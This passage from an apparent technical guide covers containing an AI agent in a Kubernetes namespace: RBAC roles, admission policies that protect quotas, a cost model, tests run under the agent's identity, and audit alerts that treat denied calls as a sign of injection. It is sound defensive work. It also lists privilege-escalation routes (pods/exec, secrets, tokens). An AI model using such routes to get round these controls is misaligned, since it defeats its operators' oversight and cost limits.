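              "configmaps", "persistentvolumeclaims"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch", "create", "update", "patch"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods"]
  verbs: ["create"]
- apiGroups: ["", "apps", "metrics.k8s.io"]
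  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "events", "replicasets",
              "resourcequotas", "limitranges"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The last rule lets the agent read its caps and the events that explain a refusal, so it doesn't have to troubleshoot blindly. The Role leaves out `delete`, so the agent can't remove programs or disks. Its Jobs should therefore set `ttlSecondsAfterFinished` so that Kubernetes cleans them up. Podala Narasimha also keeps `pods/exec`, `secrets`, `serviceaccounts/token` and all RBAC objects out of agents' roles, since each is a direct way to gain more privileges. A pod can still mount any Secret in its namespace, so `agent-dev` shouldn't contain any that matter.

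### Rules for pods and for the quota

The first policy restricts where the agent's pods run, their priority and the account they use:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: agent-dev-pods
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail      # pods slipping through when a rule has an error
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
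      operations: ["CREATE"]
      resources: ["pods"]
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      has(object.spec.nodeSelector) &&
      'example.com/pool' in object.spec.nodeSelector &&
      object.spec.nodeSelector['example.com/pool'] == 'agent' &&
      !has(object.spec.nodeName)
    message: "Pods in agent-dev must select the agent pool"
  - expression: "object.spec.priority < 0 && object.spec.preemptionPolicy == 'Never'"
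    message: "Pods in agent-dev must use the class agent-low"
  - expression: "object.spec.serviceAccountName == 'default'"
    message: "Pods in agent-dev must use the default service account"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: agent-dev-pods
spec:
  policyName: agent-dev-pods
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
  matchResources:
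    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: agent-dev
```

The three rules stop the agent from using expensive machines, evicting other pods or using an account with more permissions. The configuration doesn't need a separate rule on tolerations, because a toleration for another pool has no effect on a pod tied to the `agent` pool.

According to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, a refusal counts as "invalid" unless the rule specifies another reason. The agent therefore gets HTTP status 422 from these rules and 403 from a quota, which helps it tell the two kinds of refusal apart. Kubernetes also checks each expression for misspelled fields and lists any warnings under the policy's `status.typeChecking`. In a namespace that is already in use, the administrator can start with `validationActions: [Warn, Audit]`, which reports violations without blocking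 requests.

The administrator can add a policy for Deployments that applies the first rule to `object.spec.template.spec`, so that the agent finds out at once when a Deployment has the wrong selector. That policy has to check the priority class by name, because a template doesn't contain the numeric priority yet.

The second policy is a version of `protect-quotas` that also admits the account used for reviewed changes:

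```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: protect-quotas
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE", "DELETE"]
      resources: ["resourcequotas", "limitranges"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: not-the-namespace-controller   # namespaces that never finish deleting
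    expression: >-
      !(request.userInfo.username in [
        'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:namespace-controller',
        'system:kube-controller-manager'])
  validations:
  - expression: >-
      'platform-admins' in request.userInfo.groups ||
      request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:platform:quota-sync'
    message: "To change a cap, open a ticket with the platform team"
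---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: protect-quotas
spec:
  policyName: protect-quotas
  validationActions: [Deny, Audit]
```

The rule prevents anyone else from raising or deleting a cap, even with a Role that is too broad. Now the administrator can give the agent its permissions:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
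kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: dev-agent
  namespace: agent-dev
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: dev-agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: dev-agent
```

### Choosing the numbers

The caps should come from measurements of the agent's usual work. The administrator runs that work several times in a test namespace with a generous quota, at least once under heavy load. The actual CPU and memory use of each container shows how large its request and limit should be, and the highest `Used` figures in the quota show how many objects exist at once.

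Suppose the measurements show that each pod of the twelve-replica web service needs 0.4 cores and 1.5 GiB, with limits of twice that. The agent also runs up to five test pods of the same size. With the default `maxSurge` of 25%, an update adds three more web pods:

| | Pods | CPU requests | CPU limits | Memory requests | Memory limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web service | 12 | 4.8 | 9.6 | 18 GiB | 36 GiB |
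| Extra pods during an update | 3 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4.5 GiB | 9 GiB |
| Test pods | 5 | 2 | 4 | 7.5 GiB | 15 GiB |
| **Total** | **20** | **8** | **16** | **30 GiB** | **60 GiB** |
| Cap | 20 | 8 | 16 | 32 GiB | 64 GiB |

All twelve replicas now fit, compared with eight when the agent guessed one core for each. The guide *Kubernetes ResourceQuota and LimitRange* suggests leaving about 30% above normal use for updates. That is a good first guess, but calculating the room from `maxSurge` is more reliable, especially for small Deployments. Old pods count against the quota until they have shut down, so an update that coincides with all five tests may pause for up to 30 seconds at a time.

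Next, the administrator sets the quota to zero for every billed resource the task didn't use. The command `kubectl api-resources --namespaced --verbs=create` lists the object types in the cluster, including those operators have added.

The last step is to work out what the namespace can cost in an hour and compare it with what its owner is willing to lose. With made-up prices for storage and traffic:

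| Item | Largest amount | Price | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in the `agent` pool | 3 | $0.20 an hour | $0.60 |
| Disks | 200 GiB | $0.10 per GiB for 30 days | $0.03 |
| Outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second | 45 GB an hour, with no cap | $0.09 per GB | $4.05 |

If the owner accepts a loss of $1 an hour, the machines and disks are within that limit, but the traffic exceeds it. A NetworkPolicy that blocks connections out of the cluster removes most of the traffic risk. Without a separate pool, the first row would be $300 an hour for `highmem`, the cost bound from the section on node pools. The possible loss is the hourly figure multiplied by the time until somebody would react, which may be 64 hours over a weekend. The agent's model tokens are an additional cost and need a budget with the model's provider.

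### Testing with the agent's identity

The administrator should test the limits before starting the agent. `kubectl create token dev-agent -n agents` issues a short-lived token for the agent's account. The token should go in its own kubeconfig file, because an administrator's certificate in the same file could take precedence. With that file, `kubectl auth whoami` should print `system:serviceaccount:agents:dev-agent`.

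Most of the tests vary this pod, which also shows the fields that every manifest from the agent needs:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  generateName: limit-test-
  namespace: agent-dev
spec:
  priorityClassName: agent-low
  nodeSelector: {example.com/pool: agent}
  tolerations:
  - {key: example.com/agent, operator: Exists, effect: NoSchedule}
  containers:
  - name: test
    image: registry.k8s.io/pause:3.10
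```

The command is `kubectl create -f pod.yaml --dry-run=server -o yaml`. According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, a dry run needs the same permissions as the real request, so it tests RBAC as well as the admission rules.

| Request | Expected result | Responsible control |
|---|---|---|
| The pod above, which has no resource fields | Accepted, with a request of 0.25 cores and a limit of 0.5 filled in | LimitRange |
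| The same pod while 20 others exist | 403, `exceeded quota`, naming `pods` | ResourceQuota |
| The pod with a limit of `example.com/gpu: 1` | 403, `exceeded quota` | ResourceQuota |
| A Service of type `LoadBalancer` | 403, `exceeded quota` | ResourceQuota |
| The pod with `example.com/pool: highmem` | 422, "must select the agent pool" | `agent-dev-pods` |
| The pod with `priorityClassName: high-priority` | 422, "must use the class agent-low" | `agent-dev-pods` |
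| A new namespace, `agent-test` | 403, `cannot create resource "namespaces"` | RBAC |
| A patch that raises the quota's `pods` to 200 | 403, `cannot patch resource "resourcequotas"` | RBAC |
| The same patch from a test account that may edit quotas | 422, "open a ticket" | `protect-quotas` |

A dry run works for every row, but the second row also needs 20 real pods. Without them, 21 dry runs in a row would all succeed, because a dry run doesn't add to the recorded use. Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for dry runs, lists ResourceQuota among the plugins that had to handle this case. The administrator can fill the namespace with a 20-replica Deployment of the test pod and delete it afterwards, since the agent can't.

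The last row is necessary because RBAC blocks the agent's own patch before it reaches the policy. For the priority test, the class `high-priority` must exist, or the Priority plugin rejects the pod first, without testing the rule. In general, the message matters more than the status code, because a webhook that doesn't support dry runs also causes a rejection.

A dry run of a Deployment doesn't test the pod limits, and no dry run reaches the scheduler. To check scheduling, the administrator creates one real test pod and confirms with `kubectl get pods -o wide` that it runs on a machine in the `agent` pool. The whole table is worth repeating after each Kubernetes upgrade and each change to the policies.

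### Alerts and audit logs

The program kube-state-metrics publishes each quota's caps and recorded use for Prometheus, a widely used monitoring system. The guide suggests an alert when use passes 85% of a cap:

```
kube_resourcequota{namespace="agent-dev", type="used"}
  / ignoring(type)
kube_resourcequota{namespace="agent-dev", type="hard"} > 0.85
```

Without `ignoring(type)`, Prometheus finds no matching pairs and the alert never fires. In the sizing example, the web service and all five test pods together use exactly 85% of the pod and CPU caps, and an update briefly raises usage to 100%. A 15-minute wait keeps ordinary updates from setting off the alert.

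A second alert should cover Deployments that are already missing pods:

```
kube_deployment_status_condition{namespace="agent-dev",
  condition="ReplicaFailure", status="true"} == 1
```

The API server also counts refusals. The Kubernetes metrics reference lists `apiserver_admission_controller_admission_duration_seconds` as stable, with labels for the plugin name and whether the request was rejected. An administrator can use it to count refusals by ResourceQuota, LimitRanger and ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, but only for the whole cluster, because it has no label for the namespace or user. The count includes every retry, so one oversized Deployment can produce dozens of refusals.

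To see individual requests, the administrator can search the audit log for the agent's username. This finds everything the agent sent, including requests that RBAC refused. The `Audit` action in the two bindings adds the details of each failed rule to the log. Refused pods from a Deployment appear under the ReplicaSet controller's name, so finding them requires a second search for `exceeded quota` in the namespace.

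Podala Narasimha recommends recording each agent's normal behavior and alerting on new verbs, new namespaces or unusual request rates, and treats a burst of denied calls as a strong sign of an injection attempt. A run of quota refusals is weaker evidence, because it usually means that a cap or a manifest is sized incorrectly. An agent that deploys web services has no ordinary reason to create a namespace or edit its quota, so even one such attempt should be investigated. Every successful quota change should match a reviewed request.

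If the agent has to be stopped, deleting the RoleBinding `dev-agent` ends its access to `agent-dev`. Its pods keep running, so somebody also has to scale its Deployments to zero and stop its Jobs.

### Raising a cap

The quota lives in a repository that the agent can't change, and the `quota-sync` account applies it. A request to raise a cap can go like this:

1. The agent or a developer opens a ticket with the refused request, the quota's current use and the reason.
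2. The reviewer checks whether the pods are larger than their measured use or whether something idle could go instead.
3. The reviewer works out the new hourly cost and asks the namespace's owner if it exceeds the agreed loss.
4. A platform administrator merges the exact new numbers, with an end date if the need is temporary.
5. Before the end date, somebody scales the extra pods down, and then the old cap returns.

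Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact call and lets it expire, so an agent can't reuse it for something else. Here, the merged numbers limit what the approval covers, and the end date makes it expire.

The reviewer also has to check the pool's capacity. If the quota rises to 16 cores, more than the pool's 12, the API server will admit the extra pods, but many will stay pending until somebody adds machines.

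### When a cap is too tight

A tight quota does the most harm during an incident. Suppose traffic doubles and a HorizontalPodAutoscaler, which changes a Deployment's number of replicas according to load, raises that number to 12. If the quota has room for only eight pods, the Deployment stays at eight, a case the guide also describes. The quota also blocks an agent that tries to add replicas. If the fix is a new version of the program, the update may stall too.

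The autoscaler's `maxReplicas` therefore has to fit within the quota. Version 1.37 makes this easier to get wrong. According to the Kubernetes release announcement, autoscalers that scale on a measure such as queue length can now by default reduce an idle program to zero pods. The program then uses none of the CPU quota, and if the agent fills that space with other pods, the API server refuses the program's pods when work arrives.

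A tighter CPU quota in `agent-dev` wouldn't save money, because the company pays for all three machines either way. Removing one machine would save $144 over 30 days, but a slightly longer outage could easily cost that much. It makes sense to set the caps near the pool's capacity and to raise any cap that ordinary work reaches more than occasionally.

On-call engineers should belong to `platform-admins` so that, in urgent cases, they can raise a cap immediately and have the change reviewed the next day. They should also make the change in the repository, or `quota-sync` may restore the old cap during the repair.
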